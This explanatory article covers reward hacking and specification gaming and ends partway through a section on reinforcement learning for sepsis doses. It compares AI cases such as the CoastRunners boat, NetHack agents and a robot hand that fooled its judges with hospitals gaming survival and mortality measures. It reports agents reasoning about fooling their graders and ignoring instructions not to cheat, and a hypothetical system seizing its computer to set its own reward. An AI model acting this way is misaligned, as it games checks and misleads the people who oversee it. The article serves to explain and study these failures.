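# Reward hacking and specification gaming in medicine, transport and public services

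## What does it mean to game a proxy objective?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimise in place of the true objective, which is harder or slower to measure. For example, hospitals publish the share of patients still alive a year after an operation as a proxy for good care, and transport planners track average speeds as a proxy for easy travel. Gaming a proxy means raising the figure in a way that does not serve the true objective. People and institutions do this, and so do artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn by maximising a score. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an AI system does it.

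### Why institutions and AI designers use proxies

Nobody who runs a large public service can watch all of it, so governments use figures to manage it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, describes this method as a loop in which someone specifies the desired results in advance and in measurable form, a monitoring system compares performance with the specification, and rewards or penalties follow. Bevan and Hood regard some indirect control of this kind as necessary for any complex system. Managers can benefit too, because a published target replaces conflicting, half-stated demands that no manager could meet.

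Performance indicators cover only part of what a public service does. A few work like dials that a manager can read directly. Many more are "tin openers", a phrase Bevan and Hood borrow for figures that give reason to investigate but are not conclusive by themselves. Some parts of a service have no usable data. Governing by targets therefore means assuming that the measured part can stand for the whole, which Bevan and Hood call synecdoche. A one-year survival rate, for instance, leaves out pain, mobility and patients the hospital never admitted.

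AI designers face the same difficulty. They often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use what OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) calls "imperfect but easily measured proxies". It adds that this often works well. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, give two reasons why proxies are hard to avoid. Some goals are hard to describe exactly, such as an appropriately polite conversational tone. Others are reached so rarely that a system could never learn from them. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. An untrained program practically never does this, so designers commonly reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

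Chatbots and coding assistants in 2026 also depend on proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as a proxy for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) as a proxy for working code.

### How a learning system comes to hack its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Dharna and colleagues explain it with a home-cleaning robot that has to put away a mug. The designers write a reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a number. It might give points for bringing the mug closer to the sink and deduct points for breaking it. At first the robot moves mostly at random. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses an action in each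 situation, so that movements that led to points become more likely and movements that lost points become less likely. Because the aim is to maximize the total reward over the whole job, a step that earns nothing now can also become more likely if it leads to points later.

Suppose designers want a robot to keep a house clean, with everything where it belongs. No sensor can detect whether things are where they belong, so the designers reward the robot for keeping visible clutter low. The robot can do this by carrying a mug to the right cupboard or by shoving it under a table, which takes less effort. Training favours whichever policy collects more reward, so if hiding things is quicker, the robot will learn to hide them without any malfunction in its software.

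In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that the fault lies in the description of the task, not in the learning algorithm. They note that finding a loophole is even a good sign for someone who only wants to test algorithms. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

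One definition of specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its reward function but does badly on the true objective. Most authors use the two terms interchangeably, and Dharna and colleagues introduce one as another name for the other. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates the terms and credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition, but then lists specification gaming as only one of six categories of reward hacking.

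A more practical distinction is where the loophole lies. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, as in the visible clutter example. In other cases the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which an error in the simulated physics made possible. Designers fix the clutter problem by changing the reward and the sliding problem by correcting the simulator. Dharna and colleagues add that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment define the task together.

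A model can game a proxy objective without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites work on models trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The models partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

In the best-known early case, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race.

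### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The observation is older than the AI examples. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, choosing whichever measure of it had moved most steadily with national income and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measure a country had picked as its target. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, describes how the British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this that year at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The remark was a joke with some limited evidence behind it. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart says he is better known for this "throwaway line" than for hundreds of academic articles.

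Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article about the auditing of British universities. Her claim is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned a statistical relationship between two economic quantities. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, think that later writers have stretched the term perhaps to the point of ambiguity.

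Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's law. The American psychologist Donald Campbell published versions of it from 1969 on. It holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on that test, which corrupted the scores as a measure of what pupils knew and distorted teaching by diverting lesson time to the wrong things. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

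A proxy can also diverge from its goal when nobody is cheating. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky's *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. They are easy to illustrate with examples from hospitals and roads.

- Regressional: the gap between proxy and goal matters. The hospital at the top of this year's survival table is probably good and probably also lucky, so whoever picks the top hospital is partly picking luck.
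- Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme values. Higher average speed goes with easier travel, up to the point where drivers are going dangerously fast.
- Causal: proxy and goal occur together without the one producing the other. Wards with attentive nurses may receive more thank-you cards, but asking patients for cards will not make nurses attentive.
- Adversarial: somebody sets out to exploit the measure.

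Goodhart was right to include "tend to" in his original wording, because optimising a proxy does not always harm the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as *G* = *M* + *ξ*, where *M* is the proxy and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the two. It models optimisation by considering only cases in which *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*. In the harmless outcome, *G* stays correlated with *M* and rises to its own maximum. In the strong form of the law, the average value of *G* in the remaining cases approaches its minimum. Since *M* rises by construction, *G* can fall only if the discrepancy falls faster than the proxy rises. Whether that happens depends on the particular proxy and how hard someone optimises it, so no general law can predict it for survival rates or average speeds.

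### Four ways to raise a figure

One way to game a proxy objective is to change the measured quantity in a way that nobody wanted. The change is real and accurately recorded. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. In the combat game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields regrow. The agents let the shields recover and shot them down again instead of destroying the units. In a traffic simulator, a learning agent kept average speed high by blocking cars that were trying to merge. People also game proxies this way. The University of Bonn (2023) recounts how the French colonial government of Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets,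 presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

A second way to game a proxy is to choose which cases count, sometimes without changing the work itself. Some employment offices rated their staff by how many people they placed in jobs. Staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place, which officials came to call creaming, and those who most needed help got less of it.

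People can also game a measure by changing when or how they record a case. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the crime. Outsiders could not easily check this because there was no independent record of complaints. Other officers moved offences into less serious classes. Campbell also drew on these cases.

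The last way to game a proxy is tampering, which means altering the sensor, signal or record from which the measure is computed. A person might do this by deleting a death from a database. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an AI system's objective always has a physical form, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and that a system acting in the real world might be able to change it. They give two hypothetical examples. A navigation service could satisfy its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, rather than by giving good directions. In a more extreme case, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

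The categories can be hard to tell apart. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which showed the better attempt at grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Because the camera worked perfectly, this could be called an unintended action in the world, but its only effect was to corrupt the signal that reached the judges. To remedy this, the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to estimate, according to Dharna and colleagues.

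### A worked example

Choosing which cases count is the least obvious of the four, because every number in the record can be true. A hospital might treat 100 patients, of whom 90 survive. The next year it receives 100 patients exactly like them but refuses the 4 sickest, who all die. Two of those 4 would have lived with treatment.

| | Treats everyone | Refuses the 4 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 100 | 96 |
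| Survivors | 90 | 88 |
| Survival rate | 90% | 91.7% |
| Deaths among treated patients | 10 | 8 |
| Deaths among all 100 patients | 10 | 12 |

The hospital's survival rate rises by 1.7 percentage points, and two more people die. Excluding a group of patients raises the overall rate whenever the group's own survival rate is below it. Here the group's rate was 50% (2 of 4), against 90% overall. Refusing patients with an 89% chance of survival would also have raised the rate, but by much less per patient. A hospital that kept doing this would end up treating only people who are nearly certain to live.

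Someone who sees only the published rate cannot distinguish this from better care, because a hospital that treated all 100 patients and saved 92 would report almost the same figure. More generally, Bevan and Hood argue that when an organisation appears to have met a target, those at the centre often cannot tell which of four things has happened. Performance may be good throughout, or it may be good only where it is measured, at the expense of everything else. Staff may be "hitting the target and missing the point". Or the organisation may have missed the target and hidden the failure by manipulating the data.

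In this example, requiring the hospital to include everyone who came to it in the denominator would help. The rate would fall from 90% to 88%, so the refusals would count against the hospital. This works only as long as the sickest patients still arrive. If family doctors learn that the hospital turns such patients away and stop referring them, the larger count will leave them out too.

Not every refusal is gaming. Two of the four refused patients would have died even with treatment, and sparing them a pointless operation may have been kinder. Judging the other two refusals requires knowing that those patients would have lived with treatment, which nobody can observe outside an invented example. Investigators have to estimate it from similar patients, so arguments about gaming in medicine often become arguments about how ill the patients were to begin with.

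### Who does the gaming

The term reward hacking describes an AI system finding a loophole by itself. The designers choose a reward, and training produces a policy that collects it in an unwanted way, often one that nobody foresaw. Dharna and colleagues write that the NetHack programs did not know their behaviour was undesirable and merely maximised the feedback they received. That description fits simple agents well but some newer systems less well. Rogero reports that modern AI agents sometimes reason explicitly, in their written working notes, about how to fool the program that grades them, and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat. Results are mixed on whether more capable models do this more often.

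People who game a target usually understand its purpose. Bevan and Hood sort people who are set targets by motive. "Saints" disclose their own failings to the authorities, and "honest triers" neither advertise their failures nor massage the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the goals of those in charge but exploit the target when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide their actions. Governance by targets assumes that the two honest groups are large and will stay large. Bevan and Hood doubt that they will, since honest staff can see that they lose out when their neighbours are gaming. A regulator can question a hospital manager or appeal to the manager's sense of duty. The cleaning robot has no sense of duty and no colleagues to compare itself with, so its designers have to change the reward or the surroundings.

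Evidence that AI systems game proxy objectives is weak evidence that people do, and vice versa. An experiment in which a simulated agent exploits its reward shows what a training method can produce, but not that surgeons turn patients away. Likewise, a proven case of surgeons turning patients away does not show that medical software will do the same.

People can also use AI to game a target. Suppose the managers of the hospital above buy software that accurately predicts each patient's chance of survival, and tell the surgeons to refuse everyone below a cut-off. Only the managers are gaming the target. The software hasn't hacked a reward, because it predicts survival as its designers intended. More accurate software would make matters worse, because the managers would make fewer mistakes when picking out high-risk patients. If the managers instead let a learning system decide on admissions,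 with the survival rate as its reward, and it learned to refuse high-risk patients without anyone suggesting it, that would be reward hacking, although the published survival rate could be 91.7% in both cases.

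## How can a hospital's survival rate rise without better care?

The invented hospital raised its survival rate by refusing patients, but a hospital can also raise its rate through how it handles patients it has already treated. A one-year survival rate counts anyone alive on day 365 as a success, whatever their condition, even if they die on day 366. Staff who need a better figure therefore have a reason to keep a dying patient alive until day 365.

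### The heart transplant programme at Newark Beth Israel

In October 2019 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported that doctors at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey had discussed doing this. Its evidence included audio recordings of team meetings, medical records, text messages, and anonymous interviews with eight current and former employees. The hospital ran one of the 20 largest heart transplant programmes in the United States.

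The pressure came from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of public health insurance for older, disabled and poorer Americans. In 2007, after several widely reported mishaps at other hospitals, CMS set quality standards for transplant programmes. An algorithm calculated each programme's expected one-year survival rate. If the actual rate fell too far below that, CMS could audit the programme and, if it found serious problems, stop paying for transplants there. Many commercial insurers pay only for operations at Medicare-approved programmes, so losing approval could force a programme to close. In the decade before the investigation, more than 20 programmes lost Medicare funding, and most of them closed. Another 40 kept their funding by signing improvement agreements with CMS.

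Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran and former truck driver, received a new heart at Newark on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage and never woke up. At a meeting in April 2019, a cardiologist asked about him, and Mark Zucker, who directed the transplant programme, replied: "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." Zucker explained that 30 June was the date of the next report from the federally funded registry that publishes survival rates. If Young died after that, his death would be a problem for the following report, six months later. Zucker cautioned the team against offering Young's family palliative care, which aims to provide comfort instead of prolonging life, until September, a year after the transplant. Another doctor asked whether the family had requested an end to treatment. Zucker said they had not, and added, "We just haven't raised withdrawing it."

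The team was worried about small numbers. The hospital transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients died within a year.

| | Deaths within a year | Survivors | One-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newark, 2018 transplants | 6 of 38 | 32 | 84.2% |
| The same, if Young had died | 7 of 38 | 31 | 81.6% |
| National, January 2016 to June 2018 | | | 91.5% |

At the national rate, about three of the 38 patients would have died. Each further death lowered Newark's figure by 2.6 percentage points. An average programme of this size, in which every patient had an 8.5% risk of dying, would by chance see six or more deaths in about one year out of ten, and seven or more in about one year out of 25. A seventh death would therefore have been harder for the team to attribute to bad luck. Young's operation had already gone badly wrong by any ordinary standard, but it would lower the survival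 rate only if he died.

Keeping him in hospital was expensive. Intensive care typically cost more than $3,000 a day, according to a 2005 study that ProPublica cites, and the hospital bore the cost because it did not bill insurers until a patient left. But an improvement agreement with CMS could cost $2 million, a figure a transplant consultant called low. The programme's income was larger still, since 38 heart transplants at the typical charge of about $1.4 million each come to some $53 million in bills. Zucker told colleagues that the hospital's chief operating officer had approved a plan "to house this man indefinitely so that he doesn't become a mortality".

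Zucker also gave a moral argument for the approach, which he called "very, very unethical" but practical, because "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". This is how the people Bevan and Hood call reactive gamers reason. The argument has some force if closure would have left future patients without a transplant. But the approach also required the team to keep the choice from Young's sister Andrea, whom he had designated to make medical decisions for him, since she might have chosen differently.

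Other patients' care also depended on the one-year anniversary of their transplants. One man went in for a routine biopsy two weeks before his anniversary, and doctors admitted him because of high pressure in his heart. Three people familiar with his case said he later had no medical need to stay. According to his record, he would remain in hospital "to hit his one year anniversary". Two staff members described a similar extension for a heart and kidney transplant patient. The programme's surgeon recalled at a meeting that an earlier lung transplant patient had stayed until day 366, left for a rehabilitation centre, and died that day.

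The hospital answered that its programme had saved countless lives and had consistently met the requirements for funding and certification. It said that selected portions of long medical discussions "may distort the intent of conversations" when taken out of context. It did not answer questions about Young, although his family had signed a release. ProPublica's *Doctor Who Advocated “Unethical” Care of Vegetative Patient Is Placed on Leave* reports that the hospital put Zucker on administrative leave that month. Barry Ostrowsky, chief executive of the hospital's parent network, told state legislators that the recordings had left him "appalled and infuriated". He also maintained that Young's care had been appropriate and that an initial review had found information conflicting with the reporting, but he gave no details.

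CMS sent investigators, who concluded that the programme had placed patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious level of violation. The hospital disputed some of the findings but carried out the corrective plans CMS required. Young died on 12 September 2022. His sister later sued the hospital and members of his medical team. Much of her complaint concerns the operation itself. She alleges that very low blood pressure during surgery caused the brain damage, and that the hospital had failed to follow its own recommendation to measure blood pressure more often, made after another patient's kidneys failed a month earlier. The defendants had not yet responded in court when ProPublica reported on the suit.

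The recordings are unusually direct evidence of motive but weaker evidence of any effect on the survival rate. When a cardiologist finally raised the subject with Andrea Young in late July 2019, in a ten-minute conversation that left out the prognosis, she asked the hospital to continue standard care for the time being. Darryl Young lived for almost three years after his one-year anniversary. He might have survived the first year even if the team had told his family everything in April.

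### How often do hospitals delay deaths?

Recordings from one hospital cannot show how common the practice is, so researchers have looked for it in statistics, mostly on deaths after surgery, where the usual deadline is 30 days. If doctors keep patients alive until the deadline and then withdraw treatment, deaths should dip just before day 30 and rise just after it. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching".

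Doctors had warned that this could happen. In 2014 the National Quality Forum, an American body that endorses health care measures, received eight letters of appeal against two measures of death after coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked heart arteries. *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) summarises the letters. Some writers predicted that teams would keep patients alive until day 31 and only then turn to palliative care. Others pointed out that surgeons might refuse patients who wanted an operation but did not want weeks on life support if it went wrong. An article by three surgeons, enclosed with one letter, cited evidence that surgeons who worried about published results were more likely to refuse to withdraw life support after an operation.

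The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which had developed one of the two measures, replied that its measure gave no reason to wait for day 31. That measure counted every death before discharge, however late, as well as deaths within 30 days outside the hospital. CMS had developed the other measure, which used a fixed 30-day window.

| When and where the patient dies | Counted by CMS | Counted by the surgeons' society |
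|---|---|---|
| Day 25, in hospital | Yes | Yes |
| Day 34, in hospital | No | Yes |
| Day 25, after discharge | Yes | Yes |
| Day 34, after discharge | No | No |

In the second row, a team could gain by delay under the CMS rule. CMS defended the fixed window because it gives every patient the same period of observation. A measure that counted only deaths in hospital would favour hospitals that can easily move dying patients to a nursing facility. The surgeons' society's rule avoids the problem in the second row, but it still counts a patient who leaves hospital alive and dies on day 34 as a survivor.

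The main statistical evidence of delay comes from Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), who analysed 595,089 records of major heart surgery from a national sample of American hospital admissions between 2005 and 2009. For each day after the operation, they calculated the risk that a patient still alive and in hospital would die that day. They then used joinpoint regression, which detects changes in a trend's direction or steepness without the dates being specified in advance, and found two. The change at day 6 has an innocent explanation, since patients who recover normally go home at about that time and those with complications stay. The second came at day 30, when mortality rose abruptly. Maxwell and colleagues found no clear medical reason for this rise and suggested that doctors might be responding to the 30-day measure, but said that their data could not establish the cause.

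The date of the second change is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from day 20 to day 35, and a rise in deaths on day 20 would hurt a hospital that was gaming the measure. Late deaths are also rare, so their timing is hard to estimate. At one heart surgery centre, Mazzeffi, Zivot and colleagues counted 621 deaths in hospital among 18,348 patients over eight years (*In-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery*). Most came in the first week and few after a long stay. Discharges could also produce the pattern. If hospitals tend to transfer their more stable long-stay patients after about a month, the remaining patients will be sicker on average, and the daily risk of death will rise even though nobody has postponed a death.

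Two later studies found no sign of delay. Hua and colleagues (2017) examined bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York to see whether public reporting of 30-day mortality had delayed decisions to withdraw life support. *Using a National Representative Sample...* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the study found no evidence of increased mortality just after day 30. This counts against the suspicion about Maxwell's data, because a reaction to published figures should be easiest to see in states that publish them.

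Qiu and colleagues then searched more widely, using 1,725,291 surgical admissions in 2010 and 2011 from the same national database that Maxwell had used. The admissions came from 158 hospitals, each with at least 100 surgical patients who had stayed 30 days or longer. For each hospital, the researchers compared daily death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35. They found no statistically significant increase at any hospital and concluded that the results supported the integrity of the 30-day measure.

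The tests could hardly have found a significant change at any hospital. Running 158 tests at the usual 5% level should produce about eight false alarms, so Qiu and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests. A hospital's result counted as significant only if its *p* value, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance alone, was 0.00029 or lower. But they used a rank test, which considers only the order of the daily death rates and not their size. If each test compared five daily rates with five others, as the description of the method suggests, the most extreme outcome is that all five later days had higher death rates than all five earlier ones. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranked days into two groups of five, so chance alone produces that outcome with probability 1/252, or about 0.004. A test that looks for changes in either direction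 doubles this to 0.008. Both figures are far above 0.00029, so in that case no hospital could have had a significant result, even if it had withdrawn life support from every long-stay patient on day 31.

A survival curve for all 1.7 million patients is more informative. Qiu and colleagues saw no dramatic drop in it around day 30, which argues against delay on a very large scale. But the curve could easily hide a smaller effect, because it covers every kind of surgery and they did not analyse heart operations separately. If only heart surgeons responded to published death rates, including patients who had other operations would make their response harder to detect.

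The two studies based on the national database also miss deaths after discharge, because it records only deaths in hospital. The Newark lung patient who left on day 366 and died the same day would appear there as a live discharge. A study of the 30-day mark also cannot show what happens at one year in transplant programmes, where incentives differ. At a hospital with 1,000 bypass operations a year, one death changes the mortality rate by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points at Newark. Widespread delay after ordinary surgery therefore remains unproven, and the tests on individual hospitals do little to rule out delay at a few of them.

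### How risk adjustment works

A raw death rate is unfair to hospitals that accept very ill patients, and it rewards them for refusing such patients. The standard remedy is risk adjustment, which corrects an outcome figure for how ill the patients were to begin with. Statisticians use past cases to estimate how the risk of death depends on recorded characteristics such as age, diabetes or heart failure. They apply the resulting formula to each of a hospital's patients and add up the risks to get the number of deaths expected if the hospital were average. Then they divide the actual deaths by the expected deaths.

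Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients with a predicted risk of 1% and 100 patients with a predicted risk of 9%. The formula gives 1 + 9 = 10 expected deaths. If 10 patients die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1, so the hospital is average, and its raw death rate is 5%. A second hospital operates on 200 patients with a predicted risk of 1%, and 4 die. Its raw death rate is only 2%, but the formula gives 2 expected deaths, so its ratio is 2.

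The first hospital can gain from refusing high-risk patients only because no formula predicts risk perfectly. With a perfect formula, its expected deaths would fall as fast as its actual deaths. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that doctors probably know more about their patients than even the most detailed database contains. Two patients may both have "diabetes" in their records, although one has a much more severe case. Suppose the hospital's surgeons can see that 50 of the patients with a predicted risk of 9% really face a risk of 5%, while the other 50 face 13%, and they turn away the 50 at higher risk.

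| | Operates on all 200 | Refuses the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, from the formula | 10 | 5.5 |
| Actual deaths, on average | 10 | 3.5 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The hospital now appears to lose a third fewer patients than an average one, with the same surgeons and the same standard of care.

Dranove and colleagues give two further reasons to avoid sick patients, even if doctors know nothing that the formula leaves out. First, good and bad surgeons may get nearly the same results with fairly healthy patients and differ mainly on difficult cases, so a poor surgeon who avoids difficult cases becomes hard to tell apart from a good one. Second, outcomes vary more among very ill patients, and published figures often rest on few operations. A short run of deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a public ranking, which may hurt the surgeon more than an equally lucky run would help. A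 cautious surgeon might decline risky patients for this reason even if the adjustment is correct on average.

### Do published death rates make surgeons avoid sick patients?

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Early studies found large improvements in New York, where deaths after bypass surgery fell. But surveys suggested that deaths may have fallen because surgeons avoided sicker patients. In one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of these "report cards" they accepted only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said that it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

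Dranove and colleagues tested this with insurance records of elderly Medicare patients nationwide from 1987 to 1994. They compared how bypass surgery patients and heart attack patients changed in New York and Pennsylvania with how they changed in other states. Surgeons usually have time to decide whom to accept for bypass surgery, but heart attacks are emergencies, and patients nearly always go to hospital whether or not the state publishes death rates. If the report cards caused selection, bypass patients should have become healthier in the two states while heart attack patients did not. The study measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before they were admitted.

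| Average hospital costs in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The figures fit the prediction. After controlling for differences between states, years and hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimate that the report cards reduced the severity of illness among bypass patients by 3.7% to 5.3%. They found no decline among heart attack patients.

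They then followed the heart attack patients for a year, including those who never had an operation. Bypass surgery became more common in this group, but only among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon instead of operating. Their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. One-year mortality among all heart attack patients rose by an estimated 0.45 points, from a base of 33%, but the increase was at best marginally significant.

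When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, they found that one-year mortality fell by about one percentage point in the two states with report cards. They attribute the improvement to healthier patients, not better surgery, as in the example of the invented hospital.

The same study found that the report cards had one clear benefit. Severely ill heart attack patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues warn that their data cover at most the first four years, and that benefits could come later as patients and hospitals adjust. The main pattern held when they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with three neighbouring states, though the increase in costs was no longer statistically significant.

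Other researchers dispute that surgeons select healthier patients when results are published. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* reports on a New York study that found no evidence that high-risk patients had been forced out of state or had lost access to surgery. The American College of Cardiology's *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences* (2011) summarises research on Pennsylvania, which found that patients avoided surgeons with poor ratings or none, but that the mix of people having bypass surgery did not appear to change. In California, bypass patients were just as ill in 2006 as in 2003, when public reporting of individual results began there. Among those at highest risk, the death rate fell by 26% in relative terms, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds public reporting of heart-bypass surgery outcomes...* (2010).

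The California result is hard to reconcile with surgeons increasingly avoiding risky patients. It could still miss selection that happened at the outset, because public reporting was already under way in 2003. Like the early New York studies, it also covers only patients who were scheduled for surgery, so it leaves out anyone whom every surgeon refused.

*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, found 22 studies of how public reporting affects mortality. Twelve reported an improvement, seven no significant effect and two mixed results. Only the study by Dranove and colleagues reported a negative result. These findings make it unlikely that report cards usually increase deaths, but they don't rule out patient selection as a reason for the improvements. Selection will tend to look like an improvement in a study that follows only treated patients, so it is unclear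 how many of the twelve favourable results would remain if untreated patients were included.

KFF Health News' *Revealing Angioplasty Outcomes Didn’t Improve Patient Mortality* describes a study that compared New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, which publish angioplasty results, with seven nearby states that do not. Doctors in the three reporting states performed fewer angioplasties, especially on the sickest patients, and in Massachusetts the decline began after publication started in 2005. These doctors appear to have become more selective, but mortality among patients as a whole did not differ between the two groups of states. Doctors may have denied some people a useful treatment, spared others a futile one, or both.

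Together, these studies make it likely that some selection of patients occurred in New York and Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, but they also show that publishing death rates does not always lead to it. The evidence that sicker patients were harmed comes largely from one careful study of two states.

### Recording more deaths as palliative care

The survival target at Newark gave doctors a reason to delay palliative care, whereas the way statisticians adjusted hospital death rates in England gave hospitals a reason to record more of it. The hospital standardised mortality ratio divides a hospital's actual deaths by its expected deaths and multiplies the result by 100, so an average hospital scores 100. The expected figure takes account of whether patients' records carry a code for palliative care, because some people enter hospital to die in comfort, and a hospital that looked after many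 of them would otherwise appear dangerous.

A hospital can also use the code to improve its ratio without changing its care. Suppose it has 100 deaths and 100 expected deaths, for a ratio of 100. The formula had assigned 20 of the people who died a 20% risk of death each. If the hospital adds a palliative care code to their records, and the formula then assigns each of them a 70% risk, expected deaths rise by 20 × 0.5 = 10. The ratio becomes 100 ÷ 110 × 100, or about 91. The hospital now seems to have 9% fewer deaths than expected, although the same 100 people died after the same care.

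Qiu and colleagues cite a drastic increase between 2006 and 2013 in the share of deaths in the United Kingdom that hospitals recorded under palliative care. They treat it as an example of hospitals adjusting the data. The timing is suspicious, but the increase alone does not establish gaming. Hospitals may have provided more palliative care over those years, or begun to record care they had always provided. In the second case the new ratio would be more accurate than the old one, even if hospitals had changed their recording to get a better score.

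Staff can also make patients look sicker in the record than they are by adding or upgrading diagnoses, a practice called upcoding. Where payment depends on the diagnosis, this may also bring in more money. Qiu and colleagues cite work on heart care that describes both upcoding and changes of diagnosis that remove a case from the measure.

Competition can spread such habits even among hospitals that would prefer to avoid them. A score of 100 represents the average hospital, so each hospital's score depends partly on how the others code. Once hospitals attach palliative care codes to less severely ill patients, the codes will predict death less strongly when statisticians refit the formula to new data. A hospital that still codes sparingly will then have fewer expected deaths than its neighbours for identical patients, and its ratio will get worse. Its managers can restore the ratio by coding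 more freely too. To find out which hospitals had gone too far, an auditor would have to compare the codes with the clinical notes and check whether the patients had received palliative care.

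## What goes wrong when software learns treatment from survival records?

Survival can also serve as the reward for software that recommends treatments. Much of the research on such software concerns sepsis, in which a severe infection damages the organs. Sepsis was related to an estimated 11 million deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide (cited in Yu and Huang, 2023, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*). Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree on the right doses. Researchers hoped to find better doses by applying reinforcement learning to the records of past patients.

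### Learning doses from intensive-care records

Nobody would let an untrained program learn by trial and error on patients, so it has to learn from the doses doctors chose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues used the records of 17,898 patients. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and described the patient's condition in each with 48 numbers, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results. They sorted the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, from none to very high, which gave 25 combinations.

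A neural network then learned to estimate the value of each combination for a patient in a given condition, meaning the total reward that would follow. For a dose *a* given in condition *s*, the network aimed at

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

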